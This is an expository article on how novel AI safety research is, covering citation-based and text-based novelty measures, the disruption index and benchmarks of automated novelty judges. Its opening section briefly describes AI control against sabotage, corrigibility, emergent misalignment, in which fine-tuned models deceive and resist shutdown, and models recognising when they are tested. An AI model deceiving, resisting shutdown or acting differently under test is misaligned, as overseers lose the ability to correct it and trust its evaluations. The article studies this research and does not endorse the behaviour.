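# Novelty and incrementalism in AI safety research: measures, evidence and incentives

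## What counts as new in a research paper, and what AI safety research is

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Much of it concerns alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend. The rest includes tests for dangerous abilities, tools for monitoring systems in use, and preparation for accidents and misuse. People in the field disagree about how original its output is. Some hold that most safety papers rearrange known techniques or refine an existing line of work, while the hardest problems get little attention. Others reply that most of science looks the same when examined closely, and that showing a system is safe requires careful checking at least as much as new ideas.

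Novelty here means the degree to which a paper contains something absent from earlier work. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, define it in nearly the same way and caution that whether a paper is judged new depends on what it is compared with. No database covers every discipline and period, so almost any measurement of novelty applies only to the literature used for comparison. For example, a technique can be new to machine learning even though it is forty years old in control engineering.

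### Five things that can be new

Scholars of science have not agreed on how to classify novelty. Zhao and Zhang describe typologies ranging from three kinds (hypotheses, methods and results) to longer lists that add theories, data sources and topics. Most novelty in safety papers fits five categories: a new problem, concept, method, result, or combination of existing parts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field (Arb Research, 2025), describes work that can illustrate each.

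AI control began as a new problem. Researchers assume that an AI system may be working against its operators and ask how to get useful work from it while preventing sabotage. Corrigibility is a concept, the property of accepting correction or shutdown. It needed a name because, according to the review's companion website, an agent that optimises for a goal has a reason to resist both. Inoculation prompting is a method in which developers explicitly ask a model for mild misbehaviour during training, so that one small lapse does not lead it into bad behaviour of every sort.

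Emergent misalignment is an example of a new result. Researchers used an ordinary technique to train language models further on one narrow antisocial task, and found that the models also deceived, gave harmful advice and resisted shutdown, which nobody had trained them to do. Introspection training is new as a combination of existing methods. It trains a model to predict the output of interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal computations. Those tools already existed, as did the practice of training a model to reproduce target outputs.

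One paper can be new in several of these ways, and the kind of novelty may affect how later researchers use older work. *What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?* (Leahey, Lee and Funk, 2023) matched citation data with essays that researchers wrote about their own "Citation Classics", which are highly cited papers. New methods tended to draw later researchers away from older literature, new theories tended to send them back to it, and new results had no robust effect either way. Because the study covered only highly cited papers, it is a weak guide to ordinary ones.

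### Importance, correctness, ambition and disruption

People confuse novelty with several other qualities. A paper can be new but unimportant if nobody needed the answer. It can also be important long before anyone notices. Zhao and Zhang give the example of Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which went unrecognized for 34 years.

A paper can be new and wrong. In *zroe1's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, zroe1 reported working with a safety paper that had over 100 upvotes there and finding that it was mostly false and that its good-looking statistics depended on one very specific evaluation setup. Careful raters therefore score novelty and correctness separately. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, for example, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) told AI judges to ignore whether the method worked when rating the novelty of safety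 ideas.

An ambitious project tackles a fundamental problem and is unlikely to succeed, but would bring a large benefit if it did. Whether a project is ambitious is settled before anyone knows its outcome, so an ambitious project may produce nothing. It may also use only existing methods.

Bibliometricians measure a paper's disruption with an index from -1 to 1, which is high when later papers cite it without also citing its references. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (Lin, Evans and Wu, 2021) compares two physics papers with more than 8,000 citations each. The paper that introduced "self-organized criticality", a pattern in the behaviour of complex systems, scores 0.86. A laboratory observation of Bose-Einstein condensation, a state of matter that theorists had predicted about seventy years earlier, scores -0.58. Few physicists would call the second paper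 unimportant, but it scores low because it confirmed and extended earlier work, which later papers continued to cite along with it.

### New ideas as combinations of old ones

According to an old theory, new things come from recombination, which challenges the complaint that safety papers "only recombine". Joseph Schumpeter's *The Theory of Economic Development* (1934) described production as combining materials and forces, and economic development as carrying out "new combinations". A standard example is the printing press, which Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) breaks down into movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press.

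Schumpeter did not count every rearrangement as development, though. If a small shop became a department store through many small adjustments, he saw change and perhaps growth, but not development. Adding more mail coaches never produces a railway. The railway also combined existing parts, so recombination and incremental work are different, and a critic of safety research has to say which one is the problem.

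Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, turned the idea into a model of economic growth. In his model, new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plant varieties from existing ones. As Matt Clancy explains in the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, someone combines two existing ideas, spends enough on research and development, and with luck gets a third, which can then be combined with others. Weitzman's example is Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials for light bulb filaments.

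This process speeds up because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of ideas. N ideas make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten ideas make 45. If one pair in five yields a working idea, the stock grows to 19, which adds 126 untried pairs. If a fifth of those work, the stock reaches 44, and the next round brings it to about 199. Soon there are far more pairs than anyone can examine. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to process an abundance of possible ones into usable form. On this account, a researcher who tests whether a known pairing works is doing the scarce part of the job.

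Patent records fit the theory reasonably well. INET Oxford's *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015) summarises an analysis of the entire US patent record by Hyejin Youn and colleagues. New categories of invention were common during the industrial revolution but became much rarer from the 1870s. Most innovation since then, including during the decades of computing and biotechnology, has come from recombination. If safety papers mostly recombine existing ideas, they resemble most other innovation in that respect.

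Some researchers doubt that recombination explains the large advances. In *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined 49 million works from 1960 to 2024 and found that papers citing unusual mixtures of sources tended to be less disruptive. They also interviewed scientists about landmark breakthroughs, nearly all of which had replaced a dominant idea within their own field. However, an earlier paper by Lin and colleagues, which shares two of the three authors, found atypical papers nearly twice as likely to disrupt science as conventional ones. The disagreement is partly about measurement and remains unresolved. Li and colleagues accept that all creative thinking involves some recombination, but reject the assumption that wider mixing reliably produces more innovative work. A substantive criticism of safety research would be that its combinations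 displace no existing ideas, that they were obvious, or that nobody checks whether they work.

### The field and its boundaries

How original the field looks also depends on where one draws its edges. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, drew on more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. They sort technical safety research into four areas:

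- Risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, largely by testing what models can do and tend to do.
- Development, which covers specifying, building and verifying a system that behaves as people intend. Most alignment work sits here.
- Control, which means monitoring a finished system and intervening when necessary.
- Societal resilience, which prepares institutions for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. It became an area of its own in the 2026 edition, after a year of growing incidents.

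Arb Research defines AI safety more narrowly, as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. That leaves out misuse, policy and resilience. Work on screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from building a biological weapon with an AI system's help, is therefore a priority for Casper and colleagues but falls outside Arb's survey. The editor of the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, wanted to cover only alignment, which is narrower still, until people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work. The editor also observed that the field's live agendas had changed completely in five years. That is evidence against the view that the field is standing still, although agendas can change while the underlying techniques stay the same.

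Safety researchers publish on preprint servers, at machine learning conferences, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and in company reports. Some work appears in more than one of these places. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its study of automated alignment researchers on both its blog and a preprint server. Other work circulates only in private documents. Arb Research searched preprints, forum posts and a year of Twitter, but its reviewers concede that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that researchers can already write a paper about. A survey like this is most likely to miss early and half-formed ideas, so counts of published papers may make the field look more conventional than it is.

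AI companies, philanthropies and governments fund AI safety research. Companies pay the largest group of workers, the teams that adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. Arb Research estimates that these teams have more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense". Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, supports much of the research outside the companies, including Arb's survey. Smaller funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund also make grants, and several governments run institutes that test models and study risks.

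### When checking is worth more than a new idea

Most machine learning papers try to show that a system can do something, and one good demonstration is strong evidence that it can. A safety claim is usually that a system will not do something, even when someone tries to make it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls this an evidence-of-absence problem and argues that a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, excellent in most of AI, could conceal a catastrophe.

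Such a claim takes many trials to support. Suppose that testers run n independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. Testers therefore need roughly 3,000 trials without a failure to support the claim that a model fails less than once in a thousand uses, and about three million to support a claim of less than once in a million. Evidence on that scale comes from repeating known tests on more prompts, models and languages, which a reviewer looking for novelty would mark down as incremental. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Casper and colleagues report that some models now show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so testers need to keep rebuilding the trials.

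Replication, in which a second team repeats a study, guards against a different error, a mistake in the original experiment. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, argue that even a single replication of a single result is valuable in its own right because it helps show whether the finding is reliable and how strong the effect is. Replication is most valuable when other work depends on the result. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the plan of a group that repeats safety studies, therefore includes among its criteria whether other critical research depends on a paper and whether the paper seems unlikely to hold up.

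Some evidence suggests that the field does little of this. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. Navaie acknowledges that ten papers and a single coder provide thin evidence. The test is also harsh, because other people usually attempt a replication only after reading a paper, too late for the paper to cite it. A fairer test would follow the papers for some years. Navaie also proposes that the field reward verification at least as highly as discovery. This proposal rests more on the asymmetry of the stakes than on the pilot, and that argument is persuasive. However, verification cannot supply new techniques for problems that existing ones do not address.

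### Three claims that need different evidence

That limit worries many critics. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) retells the joke about the drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argues that alignment researchers mostly work where progress is easy, and that the hope of the field maturing into faster progress is "basically dead". His criticism is about the choice of problem, so it could apply even to a paper with a very new method. It also conflates three claims that can be true or false separately.

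One claim, a descriptive one, is that safety papers mostly recombine or extend existing work. Testing it requires a measure of novelty and a comparison group, such as other machine learning papers from the same years. The comparison is needed because Weitzman's theory would lead us to expect a high share of recombination anyway.

Another claim is that incentives make the papers incremental, because reviewers, employers and funders reward projects that are sure to yield something. Useful evidence on this claim comes from cases where researchers' rewards change and little else does. The same pattern could also arise because the field attracts people who like engineering problems, or because recombining existing ideas works.

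Counting papers cannot establish the evaluative claim that all this is bad for safety. That requires an account of what researchers would otherwise have done and whether it would have reduced the danger. One way reuse could do harm is through shared weaknesses. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if the same weakness causes all their failures. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares leading techniques on this point and finds that all but one are vulnerable to the same failure, in which good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations. Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that model the world without acting in it, is among the approaches with the fewest failure modes. It requires a large sacrifice in performance or a lot of effort, and the paper expresses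 doubt that companies afraid of falling behind will accept that.

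## Citation-based measures of novelty and disruption

Citation data can be used to score papers for novelty and to compare safety papers with the rest of science. A reference list roughly records what a paper drew on, and databases hold these lists for tens of millions of papers. Some measures look for unusual or first-time combinations in the reference list. The disruption index also uses later papers that cite the work, so it takes years to become informative.

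### Unusual pairs of journals

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) treats each journal as a body of knowledge and measures how often papers cite two journals together. It uses 17.9 million papers from the Web of Science, a large citation database. The data cover 15,613 journals, which form about 122 million possible pairs.

They began by taking every pair of references in every paper from a given year and counting how often each pair of journals occurred. The raw count is misleading, because two popular journals would often appear together even if researchers picked their references at random. So they had a computer shuffle the citation links among all the papers, while keeping fixed how many references each paper makes, how many citations it receives and how those citations spread over time. Repeated shuffles give an expected count for each pair of journals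 and a standard deviation around it. The score for the pair is then

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

A positive z marks a conventional pair, and a negative z marks a pair that occurs less often than expected by chance. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

Suppose a paper cites one article each from journals of machine learning, statistics, computer vision and animal behaviour. Four journals make six pairs. If machine learning and statistics appeared together 1,400 times that year, against an expected 100 with a standard deviation of 10, their z is 130. If machine learning and animal behaviour appeared together 30 times, against an expected 50 with a standard deviation of 8, their z is −2.5. With invented figures for the other four pairs, the paper looks like this:

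| Pair of journals | z |
|---|---|
| Machine learning and computer vision | 240 |
| Machine learning and statistics | 130 |
| Statistics and computer vision | 115 |
| Statistics and animal behaviour | 105 |
| Machine learning and animal behaviour | −2.5 |
| Computer vision and animal behaviour | −6 |

Two numbers summarise the list. The median, here 110, measures how conventional the bulk of the paper is. The 10th percentile, here −4.25 by the usual interpolation between the two lowest scores, measures how unusual its tail is. Half of all papers in the 1990s had a median above 99.5, so this imaginary paper is highly conventional, though with an unusual tail.

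Uzzi and colleagues called a paper a hit if its citations over eight years put it in the top 5 per cent. Among papers from 1990 to 2000 with both high conventionality and an unusual tail, 9.11 per cent were hits. The rate was 5.82 per cent for conventional papers without the tail, 5.33 per cent for less conventional papers with it, and 2.05 per cent for papers with neither feature. Only 6.7 per cent of papers had both. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, repeated the calculation on almost 38 million papers from another database. Papers with both features again had the highest hit rate, although the rate for the 1990s was lower, at 7.85 per cent. In their data, this group's rate fell from 9.08 per cent in the 1960s to 7.37 per cent in the 2000s.

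Citations record attention, so hit rates cannot show whether a conventional base makes work sounder or only makes an odd idea easier to accept. For the second possibility, Uzzi and colleagues give the example of Newton, who used accepted geometry to present the laws of gravitation in the *Principia* and withheld the calculus that had helped him develop them.

Most science is very conventional by this measure. In the 1990s only 2.67 per cent of papers had a median below zero. About 41 per cent had a 10th percentile below zero, so in the other 59 per cent no more than about a tenth of the pairs were rarer than expected by chance. Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2015) found that atypical pairings became rarer over time even as the number of possible pairings grew. Lin and colleagues found that the most atypical papers, those with a median below zero, fell from 3.9 per cent of the total in 1970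 to 1.4 per cent in 2000.

The sign of a z score is a safer guide than its size, because the size grows with the volume of literature. If two journals appear together twice as often as expected by chance, their z score is about 10 when the expected count is 100 but about 100 when the expected count is 10,000, since the standard deviation grows only with roughly the square root of the count. The typical paper's median z score rose from 69.0 in the 1980s to 99.5 in the 1990s, and some of that rise may come from growth in the number of papers.

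Journals are also a crude unit for AI research. Ke and colleagues excluded conference proceedings to stay close to the original method, but machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Including proceedings would solve only part of the problem, because a large machine learning conference covers topics as different as robotics and fairness. A paper could combine two of those topics for the first time without citing an unusual pair of venues.

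### Pairs that nobody had made before

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) looked for pairs of journals that were new, not just rare, meaning that no earlier paper had cited them together. For each research article published in 2001, they listed every pair of journals in its references and checked the pairs against the literature since 1980. They gave more weight to new pairs whose journals were further apart, which they measured by comparing the other journals cited alongside each one in the previous three years.

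The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two journals have the same pattern of partners and 0 when they have no partner in common. The difficulty of a new pair is 1 minus that figure, and a paper's novelty is the sum of the difficulties of all its new pairs:

novelty = Σ (1 − cosine similarity), over new pairs only

Wang and colleagues illustrate the step with five journals, J1 to J5, but three are enough to show how it works. Each column below shows how many papers in the previous three years cited one journal together with each possible partner.

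| Partner | J1 | J2 | J4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| J2 | 0 | – | 2 |
| J3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| J4 | 0 | 2 | – |
| J5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Nobody has cited J1 and J2 together, but each has been cited with J3 and with J5. Multiplying their counts for each partner and adding the products gives 3 × 6 + 0 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 33. Dividing by the lengths of the two columns, √34 and 7, gives a cosine of 0.81. The difficulty is therefore 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which means the new pair is easy to make. J1 and J4 are also a new pair, but they share only J3 as a partner. Their cosine is 15 / (√34 × √29), or 0.48, so their difficulty is 0.52. If a paper cites J1, J2 and J4, the pair J2 and J4 adds nothing because it has appeared before, and the paper's novelty is 0.19 + 0.52 = 0.71.

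A paper can score as highly novel even when few of its journal pairs are new. In 2001, for example, Peter Klein and colleagues discovered that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks histone deacetylase, which restrains gene activity. Researchers already knew a good deal about the drug and about histone deacetylase, and Klein's group connected the two. Their paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of these pairs, about 1 per cent, were new, including one that joined *Gene Expression* to the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. Its score of 6.89 put the paper in the top 1 per cent of its field for novelty.

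Of the 661,643 articles in the study, 89 per cent made no first-time pairing. Among the remaining 11 per cent, just over half made only one, and 7 per cent made more than five. These figures give a base rate for the complaint about safety research. If nine in ten safety papers also made no first-time pairing, the field would resemble science at large in 2001.

The 89 per cent figure depends on how Wang and colleagues counted new pairs of journals. They ignored the less-cited half of all journals, and counted a new pair only if a later paper reused it within three years. These filters remove trivial pairings, but they also raise the share of papers that score zero. The reuse rule makes the score depend slightly on a paper's later success, although it is meant to measure only the earlier work the paper combines. A paper can also be new in ways its references don't show. Wang and colleagues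 point out that breakthroughs may come from a new observation or instrument, and that many result from a series of incremental studies that follow up a novel idea.

About 96 per cent of the new pairs crossed a disciplinary boundary, but fewer than 8 per cent of cross-disciplinary pairs were new, so working across disciplines is not enough to score well. Neuroscience and pharmacology scored relatively high, while physics and space science scored low, perhaps because citation habits differ or because research in some fields involves less combining.

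### Higher risk and later recognition

Wang and colleagues tracked citations to these articles for 15 years, controlling for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1 per cent of its field. Compared with papers with no new pair, highly novel papers had 18 per cent higher odds of ending up in the most-cited tenth and 15 per cent higher odds of ending up in the least-cited tenth, each relative to ending up in neither.

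Highly novel papers had a larger advantage at the very top, where their odds of being among the 1 per cent most cited were 57 per cent higher. The absolute difference is small. If a comparable paper has a 1 per cent chance, a highly novel paper has a chance of about 1.6 per cent, so almost all highly novel papers still fall outside the top 1 per cent. Some of the benefit goes to other people's work, since highly novel papers had 26 per cent higher odds of being cited by a later top paper than conventional papers with the same number of citations.

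Most of this success came from other disciplines. Highly novel papers had 95 per cent higher odds of being among the papers most cited by outside fields, but no significant advantage within their own. Reviewers from a novel paper's own field may therefore struggle to recognise its value, even when they are competent and fair.

Novel papers were also slow to gain recognition. When Wang and colleagues counted citations over less than three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1 per cent. From the fourth year they were significantly more likely to be there, and the gap then widened. Papers with a new pairing but a lower novelty score took at least nine years to gain a significant advantage. Novel papers also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. For highly novel papers, the impact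 factor was about 17 per cent lower after the same adjustments.

Lin and colleagues found a similar delay using atypicality scores. Among papers from 1970, conventional ones had mostly stopped receiving late bursts of attention within a decade, but atypical ones continued to receive them. However, the overall correlation between atypicality and delayed recognition was only 0.08, so atypicality is a weak predictor of whether a paper will be recognized late.

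On this evidence, a funder who ranked safety papers by their citations after one or two years would tend to underrate the most novel ones. The delay may be shorter in AI safety, because the 2001 articles came out before preprints were routine in most fields, and safety researchers who post to preprint servers and forums may notice unusual work sooner. Slow publishing is less able to explain why novel papers had no citation advantage within their own field.

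### The disruption index

Neither kind of novelty score measures whether people stopped using the older work. Funk and Owen-Smith created the disruption index in 2017 to measure this for patents, where some inventions strengthen existing technology and others make it obsolete. Wu, Wang and Evans were the first to apply it to scientific papers, in 2019, according to *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023).

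To score a paper, one collects all the later papers that cite it or any of its references, and sorts them into three groups:

- nᵢ is the number that cite the paper and none of its references.
- nⱼ is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Suppose that 30 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 60 cite both the paper and some of its references, and 110 cite some of its references but not the paper. Then D = (30 − 60) / (30 + 60 + 110) = −30 / 200 = −0.15. The paper counts as consolidating earlier work, since two-thirds of the papers that cite it also cite its references. If 60 papers cited it without its references and 30 cited both, D would be 0.15 and the paper would count as mildly disruptive.

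The best-known finding about papers from this index is Wu, Wang and Evans's result that large teams tend to consolidate earlier work while small teams tend to disrupt it. This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Uzzi and colleagues that 49.7 per cent of papers by three or more authors had an unusual tail, against 36.1 per cent of papers by a single author. Both findings can hold if larger teams bring together more distant sources but still leave those sources in use. The index is also the basis for the much-disputed finding that papers and patents have become less disruptive since the Second World War.

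The nₖ term is meant to lower the score of a paper whose references remain popular, but Leibel and Bornmann point out that it does so only when the score is positive. In the example above, raising nₖ from 110 to 910 changes D from −0.15 to −0.03, so the paper looks less consolidating only because more people cite its sources without it. The index also takes no account of scale. If one later paper cites a work without its references, and no other paper cites the work or its references, D is 1, the highest possible score. A work with 5,000 citations in each of the first two groups scores zero, the same as a work with five in each, although the first has clearly both strengthened an old line of research and started a new one.

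The score also changes as citations arrive. Lin and colleagues compared two papers that led to Nobel Prizes. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA had a D of 0.2 in its first year, nearly 0.8 after ten years and 0.96 by 2018. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA reached −0.45 within five years and then barely changed. Across all papers from 1970, scores typically took about ten years to settle, and those of disruptive papers took longest. Much of the safety literature is younger than that, so a low score for a safety paper from 2023 might mean that it only extends earlier work, or that its readers still cite the earlier work too.

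### Combining ideas and replacing them

Atypicality describes a paper's sources, and disruption describes what later researchers do with those sources. Li and colleagues argue that the two usually do not go together, because a new idea can displace an old one only if it does the same job. Ideas that compete in this way tend to be similar, while distant ideas tend to complement each other. A product that combined a microwave oven with a television, for example, might be ingenious but would be unlikely to replace either appliance. Their argument contradicts the common view that combining distant ideas produces revolutions.

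They found the negative relation between atypicality and disruption in the 41 million articles in their data with sufficiently complete records. They measured atypicality by the 10th percentile of z, as Uzzi and colleagues had done. The relation appeared across disciplines, decades and team sizes, and it remained when they replaced journal pairs with the distance in meaning between the fields a paper cites.

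Different kinds of scientists might write the two kinds of paper, so Li and colleagues also compared 3,382 papers with their own earlier preprints. When the later version cited more unusual combinations, its disruption score tended to be lower. This comparison holds the researchers and the topic constant, but the reference list can grow between versions. In one of their examples it grew from 18 references to 33. Adding almost any well-known reference lowers D. In the earlier example, 30 papers cited the work but none of its references. If 10 of them also cite a new reference, nᵢ falls to 20 and nⱼ rises to 70. Even if the new reference brings another 40 papers into nₖ, D drops from −0.15 to −0.21, whether or not the reference is unusual. The version comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

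Lin and colleagues found the opposite, that 61 per cent of highly atypical papers were disruptive, against 36 per cent of conventional ones. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of statistic, since Lin and colleagues used the median z. The choice does change how papers are classified. The imaginary paper with a median of 110 and a 10th percentile of −4.25 is conventional by its median but atypical by its 10th percentile. Only a small group of papers, with hardly any established literature behind them, have a median below zero. About two papers in five have a 10th percentile below zero, including many that add one odd source to a standard reference list.

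This explanation may be incomplete, because Lin and colleagues reported the same pattern, more weakly, at the 10th percentile among papers from 1970, and the two teams used different databases. Whichever sign is right, the relation is weak. The earlier study's correlation between conventionality and disruption was −0.05, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation, so a paper's atypicality is almost no help in predicting whether it will displace earlier work.

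The argument that rivals are close neighbours has some separate support. Li and colleagues show that a disruption score mainly reflects whether a paper draws citations away from its single most-cited reference. Among about 50,000 highly disruptive and highly cited papers, 52 per cent shared a field with that reference, compared with 1.4 per cent if fields were assigned at random. That baseline is weak, because papers usually cite their own field. A stricter test compared disruptive papers with one another, controlling for shared field, citation counts and dates. From the bottom to the top of the disruption ranking, the topic similarity between a paper and its most-cited reference rose by about 5 percentiles. The effect is small but consistent with the argument.

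Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers is a clear case of a local search that changed a field. Its seven references were all from mainstream mathematics and logic, including work by Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and David Hilbert, so a measure of unusual journal pairs would give it a very low score. Yet its disruption score is 0.71, because later researchers took up Turing's account of mechanical computation and often cited the paper without citing its sources. Li and colleagues add that work like this can look the same as routine specialist research in its references, keywords and even full text. The difference is whether the researcher is following the existing framework or looking for where it fails.

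## Text-based measures, and how well any measure agrees with experts

A reference list shows which works a paper drew on, but not what its authors did with them. Text-based measures use the words of the paper itself. They can score a paper on the day it appears and pick out a new idea in a paper with ordinary references. Their main weakness is that authors choose their own words, so an old idea can look new if it is renamed.

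### New words and new pairs of terms

One approach is to search a large body of text for the first use of each word or phrase and credit the paper that introduced it. Sam Arts and colleagues have built such measures for patents and scientific papers, counting new words, new phrases and new combinations of words. If many later authors adopt a new term, it probably names something useful. However, the count also rises when an author renames an old idea, and it misses new ideas described in familiar words.

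A fixed vocabulary reduces the problem. Specialists label biomedical papers with Medical Subject Headings, a standard list of terms, so two papers on the same disease carry the same label whatever their authors call it. Zhao and Zhang describe a measure by Mishra and Torvik that uses these labels to work out how old a paper's concepts are and how many papers had already used them. Machine learning has no widely used equivalent. For computer science, Luo and colleagues extract terms for a paper's research question and method, and score the novelty of the combination.

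Sternlicht and Hope (2025) built CHIMERA, a database that directly records recombination in AI papers. They trained a language model on expert-annotated abstracts, then used it to extract passages in which authors describe joining two concepts or borrowing an idea from elsewhere. The same method could test the complaint about recombination by comparing safety papers with other AI papers. But it relies on authors describing what they combined, so it can easily extract "We combine A with B" but may miss a paper that does the same thing and calls the result a new framework. Earlier papers may also have already made the combinations it extracts.

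### Distance in meaning

A language model can turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the same calculation that Wang and colleagues applied to journals.

Shibayama and colleagues (2021) applied text embeddings to reference lists. As Culbert, Kenett and Mayr (2025) explain in *Investigating the originality of scientific papers across time and domain*, the method embeds the title of every work a paper cites, measures the distance between every pair of titles, and uses a chosen percentile of those distances as the score. A paper with 40 references has 780 pairs. The method is finer than counting journal pairs, because two papers from the same conference can be far apart in meaning. Citing a work on a distant topic can raise the score,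 but rewording the paper has no effect on it.

Culbert and colleagues tested a different score on 51,200 papers: the average distance between the sentences of a paper's title and abstract. Even combined with field, year and number of authors, the score explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in citations after five years. It also measures varied writing more than novelty, because it doesn't compare a paper with earlier work. An exact copy of a ten-year-old abstract would score the same as the original.

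Yin and colleagues (2023) score a paper's novelty by its distance to the nearest earlier paper. Suppose that distance is 0.22. Adding a copy of the paper to the comparison set drops the score to zero, as it should. But adding a paper at a distance of 0.25 leaves the score at 0.22, even if that paper already contains the main idea.

### Language models as judges

A large language model can also read a paper and say how new it is. Rubaiat, Sakib and Jamil (2025), in *Mapping the Evolution of Research Contributions using KnoVo*, have a model pick out features of a paper's abstract, such as its technique, dataset or test results. The model then compares the paper with related ones in its citation network, feature by feature. The score for a feature is

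share of comparisons where the paper is better + ½ × share where it is equal − share where it is worse

If the paper is better in six comparisons out of ten, equal in three and worse in one, the feature scores 0.6 + 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.65. The final score is a weighted average over the features. This formula rewards improvement as well as novelty. In one of their examples, a translation system earns credit for scoring 28.4 on a standard test where another system scored 26.54, and so could a larger version of an old system. A paper that equalled its neighbours on every feature would score 0.5 out of 1.

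Other judges rely on a literature search. AI Scientist, an automated research system, includes a judge that searches for related papers and decides whether an idea is new. RAG-Novelty gives a model the related papers and asks for a rating from 1 to 10. NovaScore splits a document into separate claims and checks whether earlier documents already contain each one. OpenNovelty writes an assessment that cites the earlier work behind each objection. All of them can make mistakes if the search misses a relevant paper or if confident writing influences the model's judgment.

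### A test that needs no expert ratings

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, test ten such systems without asking anyone how novel a paper is. They keep the paper fixed, change the set of papers used for comparison, and check whether the score moves in the right direction. Their benchmark rests on three axioms:

- Redundancy: the score should fall when the comparison set covers more of the paper's content.
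- Relevance: the score should rise when the comparison set has less to do with the paper.
- Time: the score should fall when the comparison set comes from a later period, because more of the paper's ideas will have appeared by then.

The sample contains 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research. The table gives the share of papers whose score moved the right way after each change, with ties counting as failures. A score that moved at random would pass about half the time. ARC is a simple word-matching check from another automated research system.

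| Change to the comparison set | Yin (nearest distance) | NovaScore | AI Scientist judge | RAG-Novelty | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Add a reworded copy | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Spread a quarter of its claims, reworded, over other papers | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Swap in papers from a distant field | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
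| Remove the works it cites | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Use later papers instead of the newest earlier ones | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Rewording a whole paper often defeats word matching but hardly affects the nearest distance. Spreading the paper's claims over several papers affects that distance much more, which is a serious weakness because the earlier work behind a real paper is usually spread out in the same way. Adding an exact copy of a paper to the comparison set mostly failed to lower RAG-Novelty's rating, and for more than half of the papers the rating did not change. No measure reliably passed the last test, in which later work should have made the paper look less new.

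Yin and colleagues' measure did best overall but poorly on real disputes about novelty. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had challenged a paper's novelty and named an earlier work. Adding the named work to the comparison set lowered the Yin measure's score in only 25 per cent of cases. In the rest, the score did not change because another paper in the set was already closer to the challenged paper. NovaScore's score fell in 24 per cent of cases and rose just as often.

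OpenNovelty was more promising. In a smaller test on 100 papers, it identified every exact copy, at least 96 per cent of the reworded copies, and more than three-quarters of the cases with scattered claims. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered papers. Liu and Zhai suggest combining embeddings, which catch copies with little computation, with language models that check one claim at a time. A measure could pass these tests and still be poor, because they check only the direction of a change, with one or two thousand papers for comparison.

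### Do the scores agree with experts?

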